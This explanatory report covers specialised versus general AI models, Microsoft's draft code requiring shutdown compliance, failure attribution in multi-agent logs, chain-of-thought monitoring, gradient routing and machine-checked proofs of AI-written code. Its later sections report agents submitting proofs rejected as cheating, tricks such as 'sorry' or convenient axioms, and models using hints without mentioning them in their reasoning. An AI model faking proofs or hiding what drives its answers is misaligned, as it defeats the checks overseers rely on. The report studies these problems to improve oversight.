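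Developers pay to train a model once but pay to run it every time someone uses it. Barnett therefore expects them to adapt a general model to a task and then compress it as far as they can without making it too unreliable. One method is distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one.

Suppose a general model costs 1 cent per request, while a small version made for one job costs 0.1 cents. If the small version costs $900,000 to make, it recovers that cost after 100 million requests. Keyboard auto-correction could reach that number quickly, but a tool for reviewing one firm's contracts probably never would. Barnett similarly contrasts translation, which a small model could do acceptably, with running a company, which might need the most general model available.

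The result would be many specialised models derived from a few base models, whose flaws they might inherit. Barnett also expects only a few companies to supply the base models, because training the best ones costs so much. Suleyman told Semafor that Microsoft had taken six months to match what had been the state of the art a few months earlier. A late entrant can evidently catch up, but Microsoft is one of the richest companies in the world, so its example doesn't show that companies with less money could do the same.

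### What developers build in 2026

In 2026, developers usually build a product by adapting or prompting a general model for a role and connecting it to tools. In January, Anthropic released 11 plugins for Claude Cowork, its assistant for office work. According to Outlook Business' *Microsoft May Launch Its Own AI Model This Year* (2026), users can combine skills, connections to other software and sub-agents into assistants for roles such as sales, legal work or financial analysis. The instructions and tools specialise the assistant, so users don't have to train a model for each role.

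Developers still train separate models for some kinds of data. In June, Microsoft announced seven new models covering images, voice, transcription, coding and reasoning, according to TechRadar's *‘We need an AI that places humanity first’* (2026). An earlier transcription model runs at about half the computing cost of leading rivals, Suleyman says in Exame's *Microsoft reposiciona liderança em IA com carta branca para desenvolver a 'superinteligência'* (2026). That fits Barnett's point about running costs, but the comparison is with competitors' models, so it doesn't measure what Microsoft saved by specialising. Foley's *Microsoft 2.5* (2026) reports that Microsoft is also building general models and tuning them for specific industries.

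Barnett's account fits these products best, because most of the roles draw on one broadly trained model. Ngo was right that shared faculties would push developers towards such a model. He thought training agents in simulated worlds was a likely route to it, but language models learned mostly from text. Gwern correctly expected users to prefer systems that act. Drexler was right that developers would offer AI as many task-focused services, but most of these are now roles that a general model fills. Shah was right that integrated models would overtake specialised ones on many tasks, though the products built around integrated models have remained modular.

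### Restricting systems by choice

Some developers say they will limit their systems even if a more general one would perform better. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) announced that Microsoft would build very capable systems that "tend towards the domain specific" and have limited autonomy. He argues that a series of focused systems would be easier to align and contain than one system without limits. His main example is medical diagnosis. MAI-DxO, a Microsoft orchestrator, solved 85% of a set of difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. He says the best human doctors score about 20%.

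The plan is broader than the phrase suggests. Another of Suleyman's examples is a companion that helps everyone learn, act and be productive, which would need some ability in almost every field. MAI-DxO is an orchestrator, so its restriction to medicine may lie in the software around the models it directs rather than in the models themselves.

In September 2026, Microsoft AI published the first draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*. In it, Microsoft rejects a race to build an all-purpose superintelligence that could get around human control, and accepts that its models may be less general, autonomous or capable as a result, according to InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026). The draft requires models to stay within their authorised scope and to respect attempts to interrupt or shut them down, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft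 sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026). Microsoft had not yet trained any model on the draft, and expected a revised version to guide development from 2027.

Rules of this kind restrict how a general model behaves, but they don't make it a specialised system. A model that has learned to refuse requests for a cyberattack may still be able to carry one out, unlike a translation system that never learned how to attack a computer.

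### Would competition allow it?

Suleyman admits there is a collective action problem, because developers of less safe systems may be able to move faster. In a made-up example of how this could defeat the plan, two companies each decide whether to restrict their systems. The table gives one company's profit in billions of dollars.

| | Its rival restricts | Its rival does not |
|---|---|---|
| It restricts | 3 | 1 |
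| It does not restrict | 5 | 2 |

The company earns more without restrictions, whatever its rival does. The same is true of the rival, so both leave their systems unrestricted and earn $2 billion each, although each would have earned $3 billion if both had restricted their systems. A $3 billion fine for unrestricted systems would make restriction the more profitable choice. By restricting its system, the company would then earn $3 billion instead of $2 billion if its rival also did so, and earn $1 billion instead of losing $1 billion if its rival did not.

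The problem arises only if a company loses business by restricting its system. Companies that sell weather forecasting lose very little, because their customers want the specialised model. Drexler believes the same holds for AI services in general, since he thinks they can match a general agent with no loss of efficiency. But products based on general models suggest that it doesn't hold for office work, where customers want one assistant for many kinds of task.

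Microsoft's record shows how strong the pressure is. In 2025, Suleyman rejected the idea of a race to AGI, but Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) interpreted Microsoft's announcement as a sign that it meant to catch up in that race. In February 2026, he predicted that AI would fully automate most tasks of lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff within 12 to 18 months. By November, Microsoft was sharing the training progress of a new base model, MAI-2, according to 界面新闻's *微软AI首席执行官苏莱曼：支持OpenAI提高透明度的倡议* (2026). IT之家's *微软AI负责人苏莱曼：支持OpenAI提高透明度的倡议* (2026) reports that Suleyman now said everyone in the industry was working towards safe and beneficial AGI.

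Microsoft could still keep part of its promise by building a general model and selling only restricted versions of it. Customers may prefer those versions for work where mistakes are expensive, and Gwern accepts that legal rules and the fear of disasters can slow the adoption of agents. But the company would own the general model, and it would have a reason to loosen the restrictions if a competitor succeeded.

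An agreement between companies would reduce that pressure. Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* reports that Suleyman called the draft code "a warning shot" and said it was time for AI companies to start coordinating on safety. Such an agreement would be easier to enforce if the systems lacked the restricted abilities, because a company would have to retrain them to add those abilities. If the limits were only in a general model's instructions and permissions, the company could remove them by changing a few settings.

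## What can developers inspect in a system built from parts?

Drexler argued that a system can be transparent even if its components are opaque, because its developers choose each component's task, inputs and permissions and can record the messages between components. Finding the cause of a failure in those records is still hard. The best methods in 2026 identify the exact faulty step in about half of short runs and a third of longer ones.

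### What developers can do with one part

Developers can test a part alone. In the financial-report example, engineers can test Agent C, which extracts figures from filings, by giving it filings whose figures they already know. The size of the test matters. If C misreads 1% of tables, the chance that 100 test tables reveal no error is

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

With 300 tables, the chance falls to about 5%. The choice of tables matters too. If every test table lists its figures in millions, the test cannot reveal a problem with tables that list them in thousands.

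Developers can also replace a part. If they swap only C for another document reader and the errors stop across many runs, C was probably the cause. They cannot do this with a skill spread through one large network.

A third option is to restrict what a part receives. Drexler points out that information missing from a system's inputs, both in training and in use, will also be missing from its outputs. For example, nobody could infer a Wikipedia article from knowledge of physics that included no language. A part therefore cannot pass other components information it never had, however it encodes its messages.

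This control is weaker for agents built on foundation models, which have already learned from much of the web. Cutting off C's internet access would not remove what its model learned about a company during training. The control would work for a client's confidential accounts, as long as no developer had trained the model on them.

Finally, developers can watch which services a part uses. In Drexler's example, a system that organises food production would normally call services for preparing and delivering food. If it called a service for making nerve poisons, that should trigger a warning, even if nobody understood how either one worked. Tools also make more of the work visible. If Agent D calculates the report's growth rates with a code interpreter, engineers can read the code, but they could not read a calculation done inside D's network.

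### A misread table in the financial report

Suppose that a filing lists revenue of 48,300 under the heading "in thousands of dollars". The company's revenue is therefore $48.3 million, but C reads thousands as millions and reports $48.3 billion. It makes the same mistake with the previous year's figure. The trace would contain these steps:

| Agent | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| B | The company's name | The filing and several news articles |
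| C | The filing, including the heading "in thousands of dollars" | Revenue of $48.3 billion, up from $42.0 billion |
| D | C's figures and the articles | Revenue growth of 15% |
| A | The other agents' results | A summary with revenue of $48.3 billion and growth of 15% |

An engineer who compares each agent's input with its output will find that C is the first agent to receive correct information and return something wrong. D calculated correctly from the figures it received, and its growth rate is right because both years' figures are a thousand times too large and the factor cancels out.

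For the same reason, many obvious checks would miss the error. If C misread every figure in the table in the same way, revenue minus costs would still equal profit. A useful check has to compare the table with something outside it. For example, if the company has 200 employees, C's figure implies revenue of about $240 million per employee, when the true figure is about $240,000. Ordinary software could flag any result above a few million dollars per employee.

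To prevent the error, C could return the number 48,300 and the exact words of the heading as separate items. Software would confirm that the heading appears in the filing and then do the multiplication itself.

The trace doesn't show why C went wrong. C may have missed the heading, or its model may have learned to treat figures as millions because most tables in its training data used them. Engineers can test these explanations by running C again with the heading closer to the figures, or with "thousands" changed to "millions". If C reports $48.3 billion whatever the heading is, the engineers will know that the heading has no effect on its answer, but not which calculation inside the network is responsible.

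### Finding the faulty step

The misread table is an easy case, with four steps and a known answer. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) studies harder ones. Its dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. An algorithm assembled most of these systems, and their runs have at most ten steps. The other 58 runs come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system of five agents, and last up to 130 steps.

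The task is to name the decisive error and the agent that made it. An error is decisive if correcting it, and letting the rest of the run proceed correctly from there, would turn failure into success. If several errors qualify, the earliest counts:

t* = the smallest t for which Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τₜ) = 0

Here τ is the original run, τₜ is the run with step t corrected, and Z is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. By this definition, C made the decisive error in the financial report.

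Three human experts needed about 84 hours to label the runs, or 27 minutes per run, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first labels. Zhang and colleagues then tried three ways of automating the work, mostly with GPT-4o: having the model read the whole log at once, read it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly choose which half of the log contained the mistake.

The model named the agent most accurately when it read the whole log (53.5%) and found the step most accurately when it read step by step (14.2%). Random guesses would be right about 21% of the time for the agent and 12% for the step, so the model was hardly better than chance at finding the step. On the longest logs, its accuracy at finding the step was close to zero.

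The methods were more useful for finding patterns across many runs. All three identified the agent in Magentic-One that caused the most failures, so a developer could have used them to decide which part to improve first.

### The best results of 2026

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) also used GPT-4o, but with a more careful procedure. This procedure traces the information behind the wrong result back through the log and marks where errors appear, spread or disappear. It also looks for loops in which agents keep repeating an unsuccessful step. GPT-4o then judges whether correcting each of up to four suspicious steps would have made the run succeed.

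*Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for tracing failures using two agents. The first turns a multi-agent system's log into a graph, where each node summarises a piece of work and each link records what a later piece took from an earlier one. The second follows the links backwards and checks them against the original log.

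The next table gives the percentage accuracy of these methods when the model did not know the correct answer to the original task. The 2025 row shows the highest accuracy among the three earlier methods in each column.

| Method | Short runs: agent | Short runs: step | Magentic-One: agent | Magentic-One: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| Best 2025 method, GPT-4o | 51.1 | 16.6 | 53.4 | 8.8 |
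| Error tracing, GPT-4o | 66.7 | 50.0 | 74.1 | 32.8 |
| Influence graph, Claude Opus 5 | 71.2 | 55.2 | 63.8 | 29.3 |

The two newer methods differ by only about two runs out of 58 on the Magentic-One steps, so the result doesn't show which is better. Both are far ahead of the 2025 methods. Part of the progress comes from better models. Claude Opus 5 found the right step in 46.4% of the short runs just by reading the whole log, compared with 13.5% for GPT-4o in 2025. But the error-tracing result shows that a better procedure can achieve as much with the old model.

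Much longer runs are still difficult. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) tested its method on 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps. The method found the exact step in at most 23.6% of them and came within five steps in 36.2%. It works backwards from the final result, following assignments between agents and distinctive figures that appear in more than one message. In the financial report, it would follow the figure of $48.3 billion from A's summary back to C's message.

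Luo and colleagues also gave the model the complete text of every step, with the same instructions. Accuracy fell from 23.6% to 19.3%, although the input was more than twice as long. A complete record is worth keeping, but a model may find the error more easily in a good selection from it.

Later steps can also look more suspicious than the one that caused the failure. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent clicked the wrong link at step 12 and landed on an irrelevant page. The agent's many failed attempts to recover were easier to notice than the original click, which looked ordinary.

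### What the record needs to contain

The Who&When logs contain what the agents wrote but not everything they read. If the logs for the financial report left out the filing, an engineer could not tell whether C misread the table or the company printed the wrong heading.

In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much such gaps matter. They recorded the inputs, outputs and configuration of three agent systems in 220 failed runs. Given the full record and the correct answer to the task, an agent that searched the logs identified the component at fault in 66% of runs and the step at fault in 30%. When they removed the inputs and the description of the system, these figures fell to 54% and 17%. Letting the agent rerun parts of the failed task raised its accuracy on steps to 33%.

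Chen and colleagues also assign responsibility differently. If a later agent has the job of catching a mistake, they blame that agent for missing it. Under this rule, A would be responsible in the financial report if its instructions included checking C's figures. If no agent had that job, C would be responsible. Both answers are useful because engineers could fix the problem in either place. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) introduces a benchmark that allows several defensible answers for each failure.

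Some failures have no decisive step. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) replayed 596 failed runs by customer-service agents and found a step that made success impossible in only 66 of them. In most of the others, the agent stopped before it had finished.

Labels for runs like these usually mark the point where the agent gave up, which is normally near the end. In Naagarajan and Streif's tests, a rule that always picks the last step therefore matched the label 67% to 96% of the time without reading the run. On the failures that replay could confirm, the same rule did little better than chance. They recommend reporting how much better a method does than such rules. On other data, several published methods still do clearly better than these rules.

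### Messages, explanations and computation

A message between agents is reliable evidence of what one agent sent to another. If D receives revenue figures only from C, any revenue figure D uses must either come from C's message or be invented by D. C's explanation of how it found the figure is weaker evidence. C might write that it had checked the units even if the heading did not affect its answer.

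The same problem affects chain of thought, the reasoning many models write before they answer. Researchers call this text faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) notes that models often rely on a leaked answer or a user's stated belief without mentioning it in their reasoning.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that whether text is faithful is a separate question from whether it helps a monitor. In one of their studies, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model looked for security flaws in code. They could use the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, to predict whether its reasoning identified a flaw. But a classifier that read only the text predicted this about as well, so the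 result did not show that the reasoning was faithful.

They then removed the part of the activations associated with identifying a flaw. The model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they removed random parts. This is some evidence that the written step and the verdict share a cause, although the difference is borderline with so few cases.

Even so, a jury of three OpenAI models judged the analyses poorly. The jury could read the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. It rated 42% of the DeepSeek model's analyses correctly, whereas labelling every analysis "correct" would have been right 53% of the time. Across three tested models, it labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. In one case, it unanimously accepted a false claim that certain characters would make a program write past the end of its memory. The characters could not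 do this because all the functions involved stop at the first such character.

In another study, Li and colleagues gave models hints that appealed to authority. A monitor correctly identified which answers had changed, but so did a simple rule that used only the final answer. Good monitoring results therefore don't prove that the written reasoning gave the monitor any information. Li and colleagues also tried seven kinds of internal analysis and found no compact mechanism behind the change.

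A monitor may not have the full text of a model's reasoning. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI gives users of its reasoning models only summaries of the reasoning, which may leave out doubts or corrections. Some researchers are also developing models that do their intermediate reasoning in lists of numbers instead of words. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes five conditions that monitoring depends on. These models would not meet the condition that written reasoning exists and is necessary for complex tasks.

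Developers can sometimes detect a failure better from a model's activations than from its text. Naagarajan and Streif recorded the activations of customer-service agents and measured how far each run differed from successful ones. A randomly chosen failed run differed more than a randomly chosen successful one 79% of the time. A similar comparison based on the text gave 55%, where 50% is chance. However, the text worked about as well as the activations when GPT-4o played the customer, so the size of the advantage depends on the test. Developers can use this method only if they have access to the model's internals, which they usually lack when another company runs the agent.

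### Training a network to keep its parts separate

Developers can try to create inspectable parts inside one network instead of dividing a system into several models. For example, *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method for confining a capability to parameters that developers choose in advance.

Ordinary training can change every parameter after each example. Gradient routing limits which parameters a given type of example can change. In its simplest form, the update is

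θ ← θ − η · m(x) ⊙ ∇L(x)

where θ is the list of parameters and η is the size of the training step. ∇L(x) is the gradient, which gives the effect of each parameter on the loss for example x. The mask m(x) contains a 1 for each parameter that the example may change and a 0 for every other parameter, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry.

Suppose developers want to confine knowledge of viruses to a reserved block of parameters. They label the texts about viruses and use a mask so that training on those texts changes only that block. After training, they set the block's parameters to zero and test what the model can still do. If it loses its knowledge of viruses and keeps everything else, the method has worked.

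In an early experiment, Cloud and colleagues used a network that compresses images of handwritten digits into a short code. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of the code and 5 to 9 to the other. A second network that received only the half for 5 to 9 could reconstruct those digits but not the others.

In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Shilov, Cloud and colleagues used a later version of the method to confine knowledge of biology to one block of a model trained on English Wikipedia. Removing that knowledge may also remove some other knowledge. When some of the labels were wrong, their method was better at removing biology while keeping other knowledge than deleting the labelled articles before training, possibly because unlabelled biology texts also tend to train the block that already responds to biology.

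Gradient routing shows developers where a capability is, but not how it works. They also have to choose the capability before training and label enough examples of it. It would have helped with C's mistake only if someone had already identified reading units as a separate skill.

A different approach lets training decide what each part does but discourages connections between the parts. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) describe one version in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*. They divide the neurons into clusters and measure how separate the clusters are:

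C = (sum of squared weights within clusters) / (sum of all squared weights)

A weight is a parameter that sets the strength of a connection between two neurons. C is the share of the total squared weights that lies within clusters, so if the squared weights add up to 90 within clusters and 10 between them, C is 0.9. With four equal clusters and evenly spread weights, C would be about 0.25. Training rewards the network for a high C as well as for doing its task, and researchers can then study each cluster mostly on its own.

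Golechha and colleagues tried this on small image classifiers, an arithmetic task and language models, and found that the networks learned smaller and more separate circuits. The reward for separation works against accuracy whenever a task needs information from several clusters. A high C doesn't guarantee that a cluster has a purpose people would recognise, since one cluster could contain several unrelated skills.

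### Can people name what the experts do?

Developers already use mixture-of-experts models, which contain separate parts called experts, to save computation. Any gain in how easily people can understand these models therefore requires no extra resources. Most experts do not specialise in a whole subject, but *The Expert Strikes Back* argues that many have a narrow role that people can describe.

The paper first tests whether single neurons respond to recognisable concepts, such as a part of speech or a programming language. It covers 12 models and 58 concepts. Neurons inside experts matched single concepts better than neurons in ordinary dense networks. The advantage was larger in models that used a smaller fraction of their experts at a time, and it held even when a mixture-of-experts model with 1 billion active parameters was compared with a 7-billion-parameter dense model.

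The next step was to label whole experts. A language model read 20 passages in which an expert had a strong effect and wrote one sentence about the expert's role. Another model then used that sentence to sort 20 new passages, half from that expert and half from others in the same layer. Most labels scored above 0.8 on F1, a measure that reaches 1 only if the sorting has no false alarms or misses.

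Some experts have very specific roles. One completes the names of chemicals, another continues patent documents, and a third handles the names of Iranian provinces and counties. To check that the labels described real effects, the researchers wrote new sentences meant to activate 30 of the experts. In most cases, the intended expert was among the eight in its layer that contributed most to the expected word. Sentences written for other experts did not reach a given expert at all in 80% of cases.

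These results are good evidence that many experts have a main role that people can name, but a label may leave out much of what an expert does. The labels came from passages where the expert had its strongest effects, and it may do something else where its effects are weaker. *RouterInterp* gives a reason to expect this. Language contains far more narrow topics and patterns than a layer has experts, so each expert must handle many of them, including some that may be unrelated.

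Giving experts roles in advance doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Does Role Specialization Matter for Explanation Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) warns that experts with different assigned roles may still learn largely the same things. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) concludes that developers should not expect routing to follow human categories unless training includes an explicit objective for it.

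Even an accurate label is less useful for repairs than a boundary between separate agents. If C's model had an expert for units of measurement, engineers could switch that expert off, but they would have to check every other task that used it. They could instead add a field for the table heading to C's output and leave its network unchanged.

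## What can machine-checked proofs and tests guarantee?

A model's explanation of its answer may not match the computation that produced it. This doesn't matter for a formal proof, because a proof checker checks every step, regardless of where the proof came from. People can therefore rely on a theorem without understanding or trusting the system that proved it. AI systems can also write a program together with a proof that it meets a specification, which is a precise statement of what the program should do. The proof guarantees only that the program meets the specification, and many specifications fail to capture what people wanted.

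### A short proof in Lean

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis in about 17 million lines of Lean. The proof is too long for anyone to read, but mathematicians can accept it because Lean's checker verified it, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. The same checker can verify the proof of the following theorem, which states that the sum of two even numbers is even. The line numbers are not part of the code.

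```
1  theorem even_add_even (a b : Nat)
2      (ha : ∃ m, a = 2 * m)
3      (hb : ∃ n, b = 2 * n) :
4      ∃ k, a + b = 2 * k := by
5    obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := ha
6    obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := hb
7    exact ⟨m + n, by omega⟩
```

Lines 1 to 4 are the statement, and lines 5 to 7 are the proof:

- Line 1 names the theorem and introduces two natural numbers, a and b.
- Line 2 assumes that a is even, meaning that there is some m for which a = 2m. The symbol ∃ means "there exists".
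- Line 3 assumes the same about b, with a number n.
- Line 4 gives the conclusion, that a + b is twice some number k. The word "by" starts the proof.
- Lines 5 and 6 take the numbers m and n from the assumptions and name the two equations hm and hn.
- Line 7 offers m + n as the value of k. It then calls omega, a program for whole-number arithmetic, to prove that a + b = 2(m + n).

If a is 6 and b is 10, then m is 3, n is 5 and k is 8. If an AI system wrote m * n instead of m + n in line 7, Lean would report an error.

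Omega is a complicated program and could contain bugs, but nobody has to trust it because it must produce a proof that Lean's kernel, a small checking program, then verifies. The developer ammkrn points out that this holds for any program that helps to build a proof. It also holds for language models. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers proof-writing one of their best uses, since the checker rejects any nonsense they produce and they can try again.

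### What people still have to trust

Someone still has to read lines 1 to 4, because the kernel can establish that a statement follows from the definitions and axioms, but not that it is the statement people meant. For example, if line 2 also required a to be odd, the theorem would be useless. No number is both even and odd, so the theorem would be true whatever line 4 concluded.

Definitions can mislead too. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 = 0. If a programmer used natural numbers for bank balances, a theorem that no balance falls below zero would be true even if customers could spend money they didn't have.

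A proof can also be faked with "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, or with a convenient axiom, an assumption that Lean accepts without proof. Lean can list the axioms behind a theorem, which exposes both tricks. More elaborate code could change the notation so that a statement looks right but means something else.

The Lean reference manual therefore treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs like possibly malicious ones, and recommends checking them with a tool called comparator. A person first writes the statement in a trusted file. Comparator builds the AI system's proof in an isolated environment, confirms that the statement and its definitions match the trusted file, and allows only approved axioms. In its strictest mode, it also runs several independently written kernels. People then have to trust Lean's logic, comparator and its isolated environment, and the trusted file, and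 to assume that the kernels do not all share a bug.

### Specifying a sorting function

Suppose an AI system has to write a function that sorts a list of numbers. An obvious specification is that no item in the output may be larger than the next. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no items in the wrong order.

The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. If it requires only the same values, the program can drop duplicates. The table shows three possible outputs for the input [3, 1, 2, 1].

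| Output | In order? | Same values? | Same number of each value? |
|---|---|---|---|
| [] | Yes | No | No |
| [1, 2, 3] | Yes | Yes | No |
| [1, 1, 2, 3] | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A complete specification covers every list x: sort(x) is in order, and each value appears in sort(x) exactly as often as in x.

The AI system then writes a program and a proof. A simple program sorts everything after the first item and then inserts that item in the right place. The proof starts with the empty list, which is already sorted. It then shows that if the program correctly sorts every list of some length, it also correctly sorts lists with one more item, because the insertion keeps the order and adds exactly one item. The program therefore sorts lists of every length correctly. *WybeCoder* (2026) describes AI agents that verified Heapsort, a faster and more complicated method.

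The specification still doesn't require the program to be fast. A program could try every possible ordering until it found the sorted one. For 20 items there are about 2.4 quintillion orderings, which would take 77 years to try at a billion per second. AI agents have also given up efficiency for code that is easier to verify, though less drastically. In *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026), agents that were allowed to write their own code replaced a hard-to-verify algorithm with a simpler, less efficient one in five cases. They proved all 250 specifications in those cases, compared with 201 when they had to use the original algorithms.

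### Proofs and tests

A test checks only the inputs it is run on. A function that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible pairs of inputs, so testing them all at a billion per second would take about 10^22 years. A single proof can cover every pair.

Anthropic and the company Theorem used this difference in October 2026. Many open-source libraries come with fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of generated inputs to see if it crashes. Claude turned these tests into specifications stating that no input should cause a crash. It then proved that the compiled code of 123 libraries meets these specifications, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). The work also uncovered bugs that testing had missed for years. Triggering one of them, in an image decoder, took about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory,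 according to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover only 239 entry points, inputs under 64 MB and a simplified model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. They rule out only crashes and similar failures, so an image decoder that turned every photograph into a black square could still satisfy the specification.

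Tests run the real program on a real machine, so they can reveal problems that a proof's model leaves out. For example, the confidentiality proof for seL4, an operating-system kernel, excludes timing channels, which let an attacker work out a secret from how long an operation takes. The developers have to investigate these channels by experiment.

Proofs and tests can also each catch errors that the other misses. In 2026, a general-purpose AI system translated zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean. The main theorem is that decompressing compressed data returns the original (Lean, 2026). A program that left the data unchanged would also satisfy this theorem, but a single test comparing file sizes would expose it. The theorem also applies only within a size limit, which the plain requirement doesn't have. A version from May covered only data smaller than 1 GiB (AI Engineer, 2026),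 while one from June lets the user set the limit.

### How often AI-written software passes

Drexler's forecast that models would increasingly generate code together with proofs has begun to come true. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave nine models formal specifications and asked for a program and a proof that it met them. They used Lean, as well as Dafny and Verus, whose tools find many proof steps automatically. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used CLEVER, a set of 161 small problems in which agents must also write the specification from an English description. Ye and colleagues tested agents on 43 multi-file projects.

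| Study | Success rate | Specifications that missed the intent |
|---|---|---|
| Bursuc and colleagues | Dafny 82%, Verus 44%, Lean 27% | 9% too weak and 15% badly translated, in a sample of successes |
| Sosso and colleagues | 96% of the 157 feasible problems | 80 of the 161 human-written reference specifications |
| Ye and colleagues | 27 of 43 projects | Not measured |

The three success rates are not directly comparable. Bursuc and colleagues counted a task as solved if any of the nine models solved it. The best single model reached 67% in Dafny, 31% in Verus and 18% in Lean. The 96% is for Claude Opus 4.6, which proved that its programs met its own specifications. Agents judged whether those specifications were valid, and Sosso and colleagues inspected the results.

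The best agent in Ye and colleagues' tests, running GPT-5.5, proved 87% of the specifications. A project counted as solved only if the agent proved all its specifications, because an unproved one could leave a bug undetected. For about 14% of the specifications it failed, the grader rejected the agent's proof as cheating, so the precautions against dishonest proofs are useful in practice.

Newer systems do better at some of this work. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) reports that agents given the specifications, but no special tools, solved 93 to 100 of 100 proof tasks from existing software projects.

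### When the specification is wrong

Sosso and colleagues found 80 errors in CLEVER's reference specifications, and CLEVER's developers accepted all of them. Of these, 48 were mistakes in expressing the intended idea in Lean. A common one was writing "and" instead of "if". For example, the intended rule might be "if the list is not empty, the result is its largest item", but the faulty version would be "the list is not empty, and the result is its largest item". No program can satisfy the faulty version when the list is empty.

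An impossible specification can be noticed because every attempt at a proof fails. A weak one is harder to notice because it is easier to satisfy than it should be. Sosso and colleagues found that agents completed proofs against 24 to 34 of the faulty specifications, depending on the agent, so a successful proof is poor evidence that the specification is right.

AI-written specifications can be weak as well. *Spec-Harness* (2026) describes one for a function that should swap the case of a letter. For a lowercase letter, it required only that the result be a capital letter, so a program that turned "a" into "Q" would also pass. The real program met the specification, so the verification tool reported no errors.

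A model that sees the code may also copy its faults into the specification. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tested this by giving models incorrect programs along with the requirements. Some of the resulting specifications accepted the faulty program. With GPT-5.5, 82% of these specifications matched the program's behaviour instead of the requirement, and the rest were too weak. This is a good reason to settle the specification before anyone writes the code.

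Bugs are much easier to find when the rules they break are known. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5 on 21 known logic bugs, which violate a program's often unwritten rules. The model reasoned informally about whether the code was correct, without a proof checker. It found eight bugs when it had to infer the rules and all 21 when researchers supplied them, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026).

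Google DeepMind put its human effort into the specifications when it verified libsignal, the reference implementation of the Signal messaging protocol. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof, which depend on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and processor descriptions. At 500 lines an hour, one person could read the trusted lines in 52 hours but would need 13,000 hours to read the proofs.

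Human experts reviewed every specification, and the project took four weeks, according to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026). The researchers put two old bugs back into a copy of the code, and the system proved that both versions were insecure. This was a useful check because a specification that was too weak might have allowed the bugs. The proofs still assume that the low-level cryptography works, and they don't cover every phone or app that uses Signal, according to Libnanews' *Signal*.

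### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes extending such guarantees to AI systems that act in the world. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

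Suppose an AI system controls the heater of a chemical tank that must never exceed 100 °C. The three components could be:

- World model: the temperature rises by at most 2 degrees a minute with the heater on, and does not rise with it off.
- Safety specification: the temperature never exceeds 100 °C.
- Verifier: a proof checker that examines a proof about the controller.

Once a minute, the controller reads the tank's temperature and turns the heater off if the reading is 97 °C or higher. If the temperature is below 97 °C, it will be below 99 °C a minute later. If it is between 97 °C and 99 °C, the heater is off and the temperature will not rise. A tank that starts below 99 °C therefore stays below 99 °C.

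The proof is correct, but a fire next to the tank could still overheat it. Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to include every future effect that matters to the specification, and to overestimate the danger where feasible. For instance, engineers who measured a rise of 1.5 degrees a minute could enter 2 degrees a minute in the model.

Doubt about the world model can outweigh everything else. If ε is the probability of harm when the model is right, and δ is the probability that the model is wrong, then

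P(harm) ≤ ε + δ

If ε is one in a million and δ is 1%, the upper limit on the overall risk is about 1%, and better proofs would hardly lower it.

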